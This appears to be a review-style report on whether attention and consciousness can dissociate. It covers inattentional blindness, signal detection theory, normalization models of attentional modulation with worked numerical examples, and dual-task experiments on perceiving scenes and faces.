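# Whether Consciousness and Attention Can Come Apart

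## Attention, consciousness and what would count as a dissociation

Attention means prioritising some of the available information for processing. Consciousness of a stimulus, or awareness of it, means experiencing it, so that there is something it is like to perceive it. The two usually go together. *Open and closed loops*, a 2012 paper that takes a computational approach to both processes, uses an example to show how rarely people separate the two ideas. After a performance of *Hamlet*, a friend asks a theatregoer whether she noticed that the skull came from a sheep. She could reply that she paid no attention to the skull, or that she did not consciously see that detail.

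Psychologists call it a dissociation when either attention or consciousness occurs without the other. Attention is not necessary for consciousness if a person can experience something without attending to it, and it is not sufficient if a person can attend to something without experiencing it. Evidence for one kind of dissociation is not evidence for the other. Some researchers accept that people can attend to things they do not see, but deny that anyone sees things without attending to them.

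Whether consciousness and attention can dissociate matters for research on the neural basis of experience. Experimenters often compare brain activity when people see a stimulus with activity when they miss it. If people also attend more to the stimuli they see, the comparison may pick out the neural basis of attention instead. In *Attention and consciousness*, which framed much of the later debate, Koch and Tsuchiya (2007) asked whether some of the proposed neural correlates of consciousness were really correlates of attention.

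### Experience and access

Block (1995) argued in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that the word "consciousness" covers several different things. Two of them matter here. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to see, hear or be in pain. Block thought it could not be defined without circularity and pointed to examples instead, such as the difference between hearing a sound from the left and hearing it from the right. Access consciousness is a content's availability to the rest of the mind. On Block's definition, which Stoljar quotes and examines in *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access-conscious when its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Stoljar explains "poised" as a kind of disposition, so the content has to be ready for such use but need not be in use at the moment.

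Block's main illustration is blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. An experimenter flashes a vertical line in the blind part of the patient's visual field and asks what was there. The patient says "Nothing", but guesses correctly when pressed to choose between vertical and horizontal. Some information about the line has influenced the guess, but the patient cannot volunteer it or reason from it. Block holds that stimuli in the blind field lack both kinds of consciousness.

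The harder possibility is experience without access, and much of the debate about unattended things is about whether it occurs. No experiment observes experience directly. The best evidence of what people experience is what they report, but a report is itself a sign of access, a difficulty that *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) describes. When someone fails to report an unattended object, the experimenter has found a failure of access and can only infer that the experience was missing too.

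In *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention*, Nani, Manuello and colleagues (2019) distinguish the level of consciousness, which runs from coma to full wakefulness, from its contents. The dispute over attention is about contents, such as whether a person who is wide awake experiences a particular face or line.

### What attention selects, and how

William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, a review of the field's terms and methods, finds the remark misleading because readers may take "attention" to mean alertness, the general level of arousal. A drowsy student may miss a slide in a lecture because she lacks alertness, while an alert student may miss it because she is giving her selective attention to a message. This debate concerns only selective attention. The brain needs to select because the eyes deliver too much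 information to process. Koch and Tsuchiya estimate that about a million nerve fibres leave each eye, carrying roughly a megabyte of raw information a second.

Attention is top-down when goals or a task direct it, as when a parent scans a playground for a child in a yellow shirt. It is bottom-up when a stimulus draws it by standing out, as a single yellow object does among blue ones. The division is not entirely clean. Woodman describes experiments in which people searched for a green target while irrelevant dots appeared at the edge of the display. White dots had little effect, but green ones slowed the search, so what captured attention depended partly on what people were looking for.

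Researchers can measure attention in the laboratory by its effect on response times. In the cueing task that the psychologist Michael Posner made standard, people keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while an arrow points left or right. A target then appears, usually on the side the arrow indicated. Compared with trials that have no arrow, people respond faster when the arrow pointed the right way and slower when it pointed the wrong way. Their eyes have not moved, so the difference comes from a covert shift of attention. Experiments on invisible stimuli use the same measure. If a cue that nobody sees still speeds responses to targets at its location, researchers conclude that it drew attention there.

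Attention also varies in what it selects. Spatial attention selects a place. Feature-based attention selects a property wherever it occurs. When people look for a red target, for example, their brains respond more strongly to red things even in the opposite half of the visual field. Object-based attention selects a whole thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* cites a classic demonstration by the psychologist John Duncan, in which attention shifted more readily between two places within one object than between two places equally far apart but separated by an object's edge. Attention can also be focused on one item or distributed over a whole scene. This last difference becomes a problem later in this report, because an experimenter who draws a person's focused attention to one spot may leave distributed attention more or less where it was. Any experiment described as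 "without attention" therefore needs to specify which kind of attention was missing.

### Inattentional blindness

The main reason to think attention is necessary for consciousness is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attention is busy elsewhere. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who named the effect, asked people to judge which arm of a briefly presented cross was longer. After a few trials, an extra shape appeared with the cross, and the experimenters then asked whether anything unusual had been there. In the best-known version, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted basketball passes in a film while a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the viewers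 did not mention her, and that the rate of misses exceeded 80% in some of Mack and Rock's studies.

People can fail to notice an object even when they look straight at it. *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* (2024) tested people in a lifelike virtual environment, with a task that adjusted to their performance to keep them engaged. They repeatedly failed to notice stimuli they were looking directly at.

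These failures cannot establish a claim about every case, and some people do notice the gorilla. A rival explanation, inattentional amnesia, is that people see the unattended object but forget it before anyone asks about it.

### Koch and Tsuchiya's fourfold table

Koch and Tsuchiya proposed sorting percepts and behaviours by whether they require top-down attention and whether they give rise to consciousness. This produces four categories. The paper gives several examples of each, but one of each is enough here.

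| | May occur without experience | Gives rise to experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Top-down attention not required** | An afterimage from a pattern that the person neither saw nor attended to | The gist of a briefly flashed scene |
| **Top-down attention required** | Priming by a masked word | Noticing an unexpected, unfamiliar object |

The two cells in which attention and experience are both present or both absent are uncontroversial in principle. Mack and Rock's extra shape belongs at the bottom right because people had to attend to it to see it. The afterimage at the top left was partly a conjecture in 2007, but van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch (2010), in *Consciousness and attention*, cited an experiment in which an invisible, unattended grating still left a visible afterimage.

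The argument depends on the other two cells. Priming is the influence of one stimulus on the response to a later one, and masking hides a brief stimulus by showing another just before or after it. In an experiment that Koch and Tsuchiya cite, a masked word that nobody could see primed people's responses only if they were attending when it appeared. Attention changed the word's effect without making the word visible. Gist is the general category or layout of a scene, such as "indoor" or "contains an animal". People can grasp it from a picture shown for 30 milliseconds, which Koch and Tsuchiya consider too short for top-down attention to have much effect.

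The table shows whether a percept *requires* attention, not whether any attention was present, which limits what it can prove. Koch and Tsuchiya therefore claim only that consciousness can occur in the "near absence" of attention, and they concede that people in the relevant experiments may have given the stimulus a little attention.

Their claim is also about top-down attention alone. Van Boxtel and colleagues restrict it this way because an experimenter can change what people attend to by changing their instructions, leaving the picture on the screen unchanged. Changing bottom-up attention nearly always means changing the stimulus, which might itself cause any change in experience. The restriction is sensible, but someone could accept the whole table and still hold that consciousness requires bottom-up attention. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel (2013) report in *Introduction to research topic*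 that Ana Chica and Paolo Bartolomeo take roughly this position. They regard top-down attention as neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, and bottom-up attention as necessary but not sufficient.

### What each direction has to prove

To show consciousness without attention, an experimenter has to establish that people saw a stimulus and that they were not attending to it. The first is easier to establish, because people can describe what they saw. To test the second, experimenters usually occupy people's attention with a demanding task at the centre of the screen and present another stimulus at the edge. The virtual-reality team objects that the best-known studies of this type had no procedure for verifying that attention had left the edge. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel, who are sympathetic to dissociation, grant that it seems impossible to put a person into a state of no attention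 at all.

People also cannot use introspection to settle whether they experience things they are not attending to. Someone who checks whether she is experiencing the hum of the refrigerator is already attending to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to opening the refrigerator door to find out whether the light is always on.

In experiments meant to show attention without consciousness, faster or more accurate responses can show that attention was at work. The experimenter must also prove that the stimulus was unseen and that attention went to the stimulus itself. An invisible picture that draws attention to its side of the screen may have drawn attention only to that place. The philosopher Christopher Mole has raised this objection to several well-known experiments.

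Showing a dissociation in either direction requires proving that something was absent, either attention or experience, and absence is hard to prove with finite data. Suppose a person guesses the identity of a hidden image correctly on exactly 50 of 100 two-choice trials, the score expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so the result is also compatible with a weak ability to see the image.

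The 2026 experimental paper *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* describes two decades of accumulated evidence that attention can select signals that never reach awareness. *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, a commentary from later that year, argues that claims of processing without awareness are easier to publish and spread than failures to find it, so the list of supposedly unconscious processes tends to grow and seldom shrinks. The commentary does not deny that attention and consciousness can dissociate, but it holds that researchers need to rule out every simpler sensory explanation before adding to the list. This argument seems right, and it is a reason to give individual positive findings less weight than their number might suggest.

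### Sensitivity, criterion and the word "unseen"

Much of the evidence on both sides relies on people reporting whether they saw something. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical model of such judgements, explains why a "no" can mean two different things.

The theory assumes that each look at the display yields a sample of evidence, and that the samples vary because the nervous system is noisy. When no stimulus appears, they scatter around a mean of 0. When a stimulus appears, they scatter around some higher mean. Sensitivity, or d-prime (written d′), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and it measures how well the observer can tell signal from noise. The criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before saying "seen". An experimenter can separate the two only by including trials with no stimulus. These supply a false-alarm rate *F*, the share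 of empty trials that the observer calls "seen", to set against the hit rate *H*, the share of real stimuli that the observer calls "seen":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.69) is about 0.5.

An observer with a d-prime of 1 might set the criterion 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the noise. That is half a standard deviation above the mean for real stimuli, so about 69% of the samples from real stimuli fall below the criterion, and the observer calls those stimuli "unseen". Anyone who took those answers at face value would conclude that most of the stimuli had not registered.

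In a two-alternative forced choice, the stimulus appears at one of two places and the same observer has to say which. She needs no criterion, because she can pick the place that yielded more evidence. The difference between the two samples has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so she chooses correctly with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and guessing would give 50%. Some of that success comes from stimuli she would have called "seen", but she is still right about 66% of the time on the "unseen" ones, provided both answers rest on the same sample of evidence. Her eyesight is the same in both tasks, and with a criterion of 0.5, midway between the two means, she would have called only 31% of the stimuli "unseen".

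### Subjective and objective tests of awareness

In a subjective test of awareness, observers say whether they saw the stimulus, rate its visibility or state their confidence. In an objective test, they make a forced choice and are classed as unaware only if they perform at chance. A subjective test may wrongly class a cautious observer as unaware, as the worked case shows, while a blindsight patient may wrongly pass an objective test as aware by guessing well about stimuli he says he does not see. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel describe the common practice of using the two tests together.

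Which error matters more depends on what the experimenter wants to prove. Subjective tests are a lenient way to show that people attended to something they did not see, and chance performance on a sensitive forced-choice test is much stronger evidence. Good forced-choice performance is not enough to show that people saw something they did not attend to, since they might perform well without experiencing the stimulus. Koch and Tsuchiya reply that people in such experiments can be confident of their choices and do see the stimuli, though often indistinctly.

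Nartker and colleagues applied these tools to inattentional blindness in five experiments with about 25,000 people recruited online. Each person was shown the unexpected object only once, since it would not be unexpected a second time. The researchers therefore pooled the answers and analysed the group as if it were a single observer. In the first experiment, people judged the arms of a cross shown for 200 milliseconds, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared at one side. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these "non-noticers" got it right (d-prime 0.51). In a later experiment, even the people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

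Later experiments in the series included people who saw no extra object, which gave the false-alarm rate that earlier work had lacked. In the largest of them, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted the bounces of moving squares. About 71% of those who were shown the shape said they had noticed something, against about 7% of those who were not. From these figures the researchers calculated a d-prime of 2.01 and a criterion 0.45 above the midpoint between the two means, which indicates that people as a group were reluctant to say yes. The observer in the worked case has a criterion of 1.0 on the same scale.

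This is good evidence that the usual question makes inattentive people seem blinder than they are, though the non-noticers in the five-second experiment showed little sensitivity to the object. Their d-prime was 0.23 for its shape and 0.12 for its colour, which for an unbiased observer means about 55% and 52% correct, and they could not say above chance which side it had been on. Nartker and colleagues allow that such performance might be unconscious, as most researchers take blindsight to be, but they think an explicit judgement about a stimulus is reason to presume some awareness of it. They also suggest that awareness of certain features survives inattention. That would be consciousness without attention only if the line or shape received no attention at all, and having people judge a cross or count bounces does not guarantee this.

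## How attention strengthens one neural signal over another

The effect of any leftover attention depends on how attention changes the brain's response to a stimulus. Neuroscientists have studied this mostly by recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. In the standard case, two stimuli appear inside one neuron's receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can change that neuron's firing.

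### Biased competition

Receptive fields get larger from one stage of visual processing to the next. In *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, Desimone and Duncan (1995) give their typical size near the centre of gaze as about 0.2 degrees of visual angle in V1, the primary visual cortex, 3 degrees in the intermediate area V4, and 25 degrees in TE, a temporal-lobe area important for recognising objects. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.) A neuron with a large field can respond to an object anywhere in a wide area, but several objects will often fall inside that area together. The neuron has only one firing rate to represent them all, so each added object makes that rate less informative about the others.

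Desimone and Duncan proposed that objects compete for representation, meaning that a neuron's response to one object comes at the expense of its response to another, and that attention biases this competition. The bias can be bottom-up or top-down. A top-down bias comes from the "attentional template", a short-term description of what the person is looking for. On this account, attention is the combined effect of many mechanisms that resolve competition for perception and for the control of behaviour, rather than a spotlight that brightens whatever it falls on.

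The main evidence came from a 1985 experiment by Desimone and Jeffrey Moran. Monkeys judged a target at one location and ignored a distractor at another. When both lay inside the receptive field of a V4 neuron, the neuron responded almost as if the distractor were absent. When one of the two lay outside the field, attention made no difference to the response. But Brad Motter later recorded effects of attention even when only one stimulus lay in the field, in displays with many distractors. Further studies still confirmed that attention has a much larger effect in V4 when target and distractor share a receptive field.

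The competition also takes time. In another experiment that Desimone and Duncan describe, monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then looked towards the matching picture (the target) in a new display. Neurons in the temporal lobe at first responded to their preferred picture whether or not it was the target. About 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved, the response fell if that picture was not the target. So a stimulus produces a substantial response before it loses the competition.

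### Normalization

Biased competition describes an outcome but not the computation that produces it. Two papers from 2009 proposed that the computation is normalization, the division of a neuron's drive by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Vision scientists already used normalization to explain why a neuron's response levels off as contrast rises, and why its strong response to one stimulus can weaken when a second stimulus that barely excites it is added.

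Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, describe a whole population of neurons, each identified by the centre of its receptive field, *x*, and the orientation it prefers, θ. Apart from a final threshold, the response R of each neuron is

R(x, θ) = A(x, θ) · E(x, θ) / [S(x, θ) + σ]

E is the stimulus drive, the response the stimulus would produce without suppression or attention. A is the attention field, a map of multipliers. In the simplest case, these are greater than 1 at the attended places or features and equal to 1 everywhere else. S is the suppressive drive, an average of A · E over neurons with a wider range of locations and preferred orientations. The constant σ sets how much contrast a neuron needs to reach half its maximum response. A neuron fires only when R exceeds a threshold T, and its firing rate is proportional to the excess.

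Attention enters the equation twice because S is computed from A · E. Attending to a stimulus increases both its drive to the neurons that prefer it and its contribution to the suppression of their neighbours. Attention can therefore lower a neuron's response even though no multiplier is below 1.

Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, start from one neuron with two stimuli in its field. Leaving out an exponent that allows for nonlinear summation, their model is a weighted average:

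R = (N₁ · I₁ + N₂ · I₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the direct inputs from the two stimuli. N₁ and N₂ are their normalization terms, which rise with contrast from a small baseline towards 1. Attending to a stimulus makes its normalization term rise more steeply but leaves its direct input unchanged, so attention works only by changing the weights in the average. In Reynolds and Heeger's model, attention instead multiplies the drive before the division.

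### A worked example

A simplified formula shows what the two models have in common. The numbers are invented for illustration.

R = (a₁ · w₁ · c₁ + a₂ · w₂ · c₂) / (a₁ · c₁ + a₂ · c₂ + s)

R is the neuron's response in spikes per second. The weights w₁ = 60 and w₂ = 10 set how strongly each stimulus drives the neuron, so stimulus 1 is its preferred stimulus. The contrasts c₁ and c₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, are both 0.5. The attention factors a₁ and a₂ are 1 for an unattended stimulus and 4 for an attended one. The constant s = 0.1 corresponds to σ.

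| Stimuli in the receptive field | Attention | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Elsewhere | (30 + 5) / 1.1 | 32 |
| Both | On the preferred stimulus | (120 + 5) / 2.6 | 48 |
| Both | On the other stimulus | (30 + 20) / 2.6 | 19 |
| Preferred only | Elsewhere | 30 / 0.6 | 50 |
| Preferred only | On the preferred stimulus | 120 / 2.1 | 57 |

Adding the weaker stimulus cuts the response from 50 to 32 spikes per second, although that stimulus alone would excite the neuron slightly. Attending to the preferred stimulus nearly restores the original response. Moving attention from one stimulus to the other changes the response by 29 spikes per second, while directing it to a stimulus shown alone changes the response by only 7. In Lee and Maunsell's own simulation, shifting attention between two stimuli had about six times the effect of shifting it towards a single one.

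Attention thus matters most where stimuli compete. In experiments that use a central task to draw attention away from a lone picture, few V4 neurons would have both the picture and the task's stimuli in their receptive fields, so withdrawing attention should weaken the picture's signal there only modestly. Receptive fields in TE are far larger, so the picture and the task's stimuli could still compete there.

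### Contrast gain and response gain

Researchers long disagreed about how attention boosts the response to a single stimulus. Under contrast gain, attention acts like an increase in the stimulus's contrast, so it helps most with faint or moderate stimuli and hardly at all once the response has levelled off. Under response gain, attention multiplies the response by the same factor at every contrast. Reynolds and Heeger compare two experiments on V4 neurons that seemed to conflict. In one, published in 2000, attention had only a modest effect at high contrast. In the other, published in 2006, it raised firing rates by about 80% at low contrast and about 20% at high contrast.

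Their model can produce either pattern, depending on the size of the attended region relative to the stimulus. Without attention, a small stimulus of contrast c produces the response

r(c) = α · c / (c + σ)

where α is the maximum response. If attention covers the whole area that contributes to both drive and suppression, it multiplies c by the same factor γ above and below the line:

r(c) = α · γc / (γc + σ) = α · c / (c + σ/γ)

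The maximum stays at α, but the neuron reaches half of it at a contrast γ times lower. That is pure contrast gain. Now suppose that the stimulus is large and attention covers only its centre. The unattended surround still contributes to suppression, with a strength β between 0 and 1:

r(c) = α · γc / (γc + βc + σ)

At high contrast this approaches α · γ / (γ + β), which is larger than the unattended limit of α / (1 + β), so attention now also raises the maximum response.

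The effect is easiest to see by keeping one large stimulus and changing only the spread of attention. With α = 60, σ = 0.1, β = 0.9 and γ = 4, again chosen only for illustration, the responses are:

| Attention | Contrast 0.05 | Contrast 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | 15 | 30 |
| Spread over the whole stimulus | 25 | 31 |
| Confined to its centre | 35 | 48 |

Spread attention raises the response to the faint stimulus by about 60% and to the strong one by 4%. Focused attention still raises the response by 60% at full contrast, and by even more at low contrast. The effect is therefore mixed but mostly response gain, much as in the 2006 recordings.

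Reynolds and Heeger point out that the stimuli were small for the neurons' receptive fields in the 2000 experiment but filled them in the 2006 experiment. They also suspect that the monkeys in 2006 focused more narrowly because they had to move their eyes accurately to the target. This explanation came after the fact, and neither team had measured the attended region. *Deconstructing Interocular Suppression* (2015) reports that later behavioural experiments deliberately varied the region's size and found the predicted change between contrast gain and response gain. Feature-based attention appears to behave differently. *Temporal attention affects contrast response function by response gain* (2023) reports that it produced response gain whether the range of attended features was wide or narrow. *Frequency-dependent modulation of foveal contrast sensitivity by fine-scale exogenously triggered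 attention* (2026) found both kinds of gain at the very centre of gaze, where a cue drew attention automatically.

### Tests on neurons and in human brains

Lee and Maunsell tested their normalization model on 25 neurons in MT, a cortical area specialised for motion. Two patterns drifted in opposite directions inside each neuron's receptive field. In one task, the patterns had equal contrast and the monkey shifted attention between them. In the other, the monkey attended to a distant location while the patterns' relative contrast varied. With four adjustable parameters for 30 measurements per neuron, the model explained a median of 95% of the variance in the mean responses. That fit is only moderately impressive with so many parameters. It is stronger evidence that neurons that responded little to changes in relative contrast also responded little to shifts of attention, as expected if attention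 acts through normalization.

Verhoef and Maunsell (2016) ran a much larger test in *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*. They recorded 728 V4 neurons in two monkeys trained to detect a faint white spot on one of several striped patches. A cue indicated where the spot would probably appear, and it strongly affected performance. One monkey, for example, detected 79% of spots at the cued place, 42% at the neighbouring place and 30% on the other side of the screen. The researchers fitted half of the data with a formula very close to the one in the worked example, except that the strength of suppression could differ between locations. When they tested the formula on the other half, it explained a median of 87% of the variance.

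Two neurons show why attention affects some cells much more than others. In one, adding a second patch cut the response to the preferred patch by about 36%, and the neuron fired nearly three times as fast when the monkey attended to the preferred patch as when it attended to the other. In the other neuron, a second patch just outside the receptive field reduced the response by only about 10%, and moving attention between the patches changed the firing rate by about 17%. Across the sample, attention had a strong effect only when a neuron responded very differently to the two patches and one patch suppressed its response to the other.

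Daliri, Kozyrev and Treue (2016), in *Attention enhances stimulus representations in macaque visual cortex*, tested the theory by varying the share of dots that moved together in a pattern, rather than its contrast, while recording from 80 MT neurons. Each neuron's receptive field also contained a second pattern moving in the neuron's non-preferred direction. The neurons' maximum response was 19% higher when the monkeys attended to a pattern elsewhere than when they attended to this competitor. The proportional effect did not depend on the share of dots moving together. Reynolds and Heeger's model predicts this because suppression in the model depends on a pattern's contrast, not on its mixture of directions.

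Brain scans extend the evidence to people. Doostani, Hossein-Zadeh and colleagues (2023), in *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex*, showed 19 people semi-transparent pictures of bodies and houses, sometimes overlaid so that people could not single out one picture by attending to its location. A normalization model predicted responses in the visual cortex better than models that added or averaged the responses to the two pictures. The researchers fitted all three models to half of the scans and tested them on the rest, so the normalization model's extra parameters did not account for its advantage.

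Brain scans had seemed to contradict the theory because they usually show attention adding the same amount of activity at every contrast, which is neither contrast gain nor response gain. Hara, Pestilli and Gardner (2014) offer an explanation in *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations*. They estimated from the scans of five people that the attended region was about 1.4 times as wide as the region the stimulus drove, and put that figure into the model. Simulated neurons well matched to the stimulus showed response gain, and poorly matched ones showed contrast gain. The average response across all the simulated neurons rose by a roughly constant amount at every contrast, as in the scans.

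### Where the model fails

V1 fits the theory least well. In *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1*, Sanayei, Herrero and colleagues (2015) recorded 105 V1 neurons and compared 18 models. Attention affected both the drive and the suppression in some models, and only multiplied or added to the drive in others. The models in which attention bypassed normalization best explained most neurons. The paper also cites a V4 study in which attention worked through normalization in fewer than 40% of neurons. The V1 experiment could not test the standard case of two separate stimuli in one receptive field, because V1 receptive fields are too small, so it used a ring of surrounding bars instead. Still, it compared rival models directly, which many of the tests that support the theory did not do.

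More recent work has not settled how attention affects V1. Doostani and colleagues found little or no reliable effect there. *Modulation of Visual Contrast Perception Associated With Dorsal Attention Network Connectivity* (2026), which recorded the brain's magnetic fields, found that covert attention multiplied V1 activity across contrasts. Such response gain could come from a narrow attention field acting through normalization or from attention that bypasses normalization, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

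In Lee and Maunsell's version, attention also leaves a neuron's spontaneous firing unchanged, but attending to an empty part of a V4 neuron's receptive field can raise its firing before any stimulus appears. Reynolds and Heeger reproduce such effects by adding a small baseline to the stimulus drive. Their model can also fit contrast gain, response gain or a mixture if researchers choose the size of the attention field after the experiment, so experiments that measure or control that size should carry the most weight.

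### Amplification without a variable for experience

Reynolds and Heeger call their model a mathematical abstraction. It does not specify the circuits that carry it out or explain what sets the attention field, which the modeller supplies. *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that part of the signal comes from the frontal eye field, a region that also helps to control eye movements. The review also notes that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, helps to control spatial attention in monkeys, yet the effects of goal-directed attention on neurons in visual cortex do not depend on it. Attention must therefore involve more than amplification in visual cortex.

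The model has no variable for experience either. Desimone and Duncan remark that people are aware of attended stimuli and largely unaware of unattended ones, but they offer this as an observation about what attention is like, not as part of the mechanism. Attention does affect how things look. Daliri and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged two patterns equal in contrast when the attended one was slightly fainter. Increased firing might explain this, but only with a further assumption about how firing relates to appearance.

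In the worked example, the conclusion depends on such an assumption. When attention goes to the competitor, the preferred stimulus still contributes about 12 of the neuron's 19 spikes per second. If 12 were enough for a person to experience the stimulus, they could be conscious of it without attending to it. If experience needed 20, the stimulus would go unseen until attention raised its contribution to 46. If experience needed 50, attention would strengthen the signal without making the stimulus visible. The equation is the same in all three cases, and it gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another or to think that experience depends on a threshold at all.

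## Seeing the gist of a scene during a demanding task

Researchers who think people can be conscious of things without top-down attention rely heavily on experiments with photographs of natural scenes. In these experiments, people seem able to tell what kind of scene a photograph shows even while they do a hard task elsewhere on the screen.

### Letters at the centre, a photograph at the edge

The best-known demonstration is in *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention* (Li, VanRullen and colleagues, 2002). Five letters, each a T or an L turned to a random angle, appeared near the centre of gaze, and people had to decide whether all five were the same. After 133 to 240 milliseconds, depending on the person, five Fs replaced the letters to mask them. Meanwhile, a colour photograph flashed for 27 milliseconds at an unpredictable place about 6 degrees from the centre,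 followed by its own mask. Half of the photographs contained an animal. People held down a mouse button and released it as fast as they could if they saw an animal.

When people did each task on its own, they averaged 77% correct on the letters and 76% on the photographs. When they did both at once, none of the five people tested did significantly worse at either. The unchanged letter scores are the evidence that attention had stayed at the centre. If someone had attended to the photograph first and then switched to the letters, they would have lost at least 80 milliseconds of the time available for the letters, because the photograph disappeared 80 milliseconds after the letters came on. In a separate test, taking away only 66 milliseconds cut accuracy on the letters from 77% to 66%.

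Li and colleagues then kept the letter task but replaced the photograph with tasks that sound much easier. People had to tell a single T from an L, or say whether the red half of a split disk was on the left or the right. They scored 74% and 78% on these tasks alone. When they also did the letter task, both scores fell to 51%, where guessing gives 50%, even though people could detect an animal in a photograph they had never seen before while doing the same letter task.

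The result also held when people looked for vehicles instead of animals. In both tasks, many of the pictures without the target showed the other category, so people could not have succeeded just by detecting an object in the foreground.

People responded to the photographs more slowly when they also had to judge the letters, taking 608 milliseconds instead of 491. Li and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the difficulty of preparing two responses at once, though they accept that attention also speeds up perception.

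The sample is a bigger worry, since two of the five people had co-written the paper. Learning to do both tasks together also usually took more than ten hours. Practice alone cannot explain the result, because people practised the disk and single-letter tasks just as much and still failed at them. But a test on five people can easily miss a small drop in performance, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule one out.

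### How to read a dual-task plot

Researchers plot such results with central-task accuracy on the horizontal axis and peripheral-task accuracy on the vertical axis. A person's two single-task scores mark a corner on the plot, for example at 77% on the central task and 76% on the peripheral task. Each block of dual-task trials adds one point.

If the points cluster around the corner, the person did the two tasks together as well as she did each alone. If they lie directly below the corner, she kept up the central task at the expense of the peripheral one, and points at a height of 50% mean she was guessing about the peripheral stimulus. If they lie to the left of the corner, she neglected the letters, so those blocks cannot show what she would see while attending to them. In Li and colleagues' plots, the points for the blocks with photographs cluster around the corner.

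People differ in how well they do each task alone, so researchers often rescale the peripheral scores before comparing them:

normalized score = ½ + ½ · (P₂ − ½) / (P₁ − ½)

P₁ is a person's accuracy on the peripheral task alone, and P₂ is her accuracy with the central task added. The formula turns single-task accuracy into 100% and leaves chance at 50%. This can make losses look smaller than they are. A person with a normalized score of 80% has lost two fifths of her advantage over guessing, not one fifth.

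### Telling male from female faces

The photographs in the 2002 experiment varied so much that many different features might have revealed an animal. In *Face-gender Discrimination in the Near-Absence of Attention*, Reddy therefore kept the same central letters but asked people to make a finer judgement, whether a face was male or female. All the faces had the same parts in the same arrangement, and none had facial hair. Each face stayed on the screen for 133 to 160 milliseconds before a mask covered it.

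The table gives average accuracy in each experiment. The last column, calculated from those averages, shows how much of people's advantage over guessing remained when they also did the letter task.

| Peripheral task | Alone | With the letters | Advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces used in training | 77.6% | 74.9% | 90% |
| New faces | 79.1% | 75.6% | 88% |
| Faces, after training only on animals and vehicles | 75.9% | 69.7% | 76% |
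| Upright faces, second group | 75.5% | 71.3% | 84% |
| Upside-down faces, second group | 71.7% | 59.7% | 45% |
| Red and green disks, second group | 76.1% | 51.8% | 7% |

Upside-down faces have the same colours, contrast and fine detail as upright ones. If people had relied on these cues, the second task should have reduced their performance equally for upright and upside-down faces, but the reductions differed greatly. People had not memorised the faces either. After seeing some of them 18 to 30 times, they could tell them from new faces only 52% of the time.

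Reddy concludes that people can judge a face's gender with little or no spatial attention. "Little" fits the scores better than "no", because accuracy on upright faces fell in all four comparisons. Only one of those falls was statistically significant at the group level, but each group had six people and the test did not pair each person's two scores, which makes a small, consistent loss harder to detect. As Reddy notes, people might lose a few points just from keeping two goals in mind and making two responses. But the disk task made the same demands, and scores on it fell almost to chance, so these demands might explain the small losses but not the difference between faces and disks.

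Reddy, Reddy and Koch, in *Face identification in the near-absence of focal attention*, found only a modest loss even when people had to identify individual faces, including those of celebrities. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* argues that performance depends on whether the task uses natural or familiar categories, rather than on how complicated the picture is. "Red on the left" is not a familiar category in the way that a face is. Neurons in the later visual areas respond selectively to faces and to some other kinds of object, so a first pass of signals through the visual system may be enough to activate them.

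### Harder main tasks and unexpected scenes

The critics' main objection is that the letter task was too easy to use up people's attention. Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama (2011), in *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention*, replaced it with tasks that demanded continuous attention. One was tracking moving discs, and the other was keeping track of a particular number in a rapid stream of letters and numbers. On the final trial, a natural scene, such as a mountain, appeared in the background, and participants showed inattentional blindness to it. According to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, perception of the scene got worse as the main task got harder.

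Cohen and colleagues also ran dual-task experiments, and the extra task impaired scene perception only when it was demanding enough. This explains how the earlier studies could have found almost no loss, but not why participants did so badly with the disks. If the letter task left some attention to spare, it was enough for an animal or a face but not for a two-coloured disk. Perceiving natural scenes would then need very little attention, which is close to what defenders of the "near absence" claim had said.

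Arien Mack and Clarke reached a similar conclusion in 2012. Brand and Johnson (2014), in *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures*, cite their work as evidence that scene perception depends on attention. Mack and Clarke used the cross task from the original inattentional blindness studies, but flashed one of twelve scenes with the cross instead of a small extra shape. Across four experiments with 240 people, 82% reported the gist when they attended fully to the scene, 65% when they divided their attention between the cross and the scene, and 17% when they attended only to the cross. In the last experiment, the scene appeared twice while people were attending only to the cross, and most still missed it.

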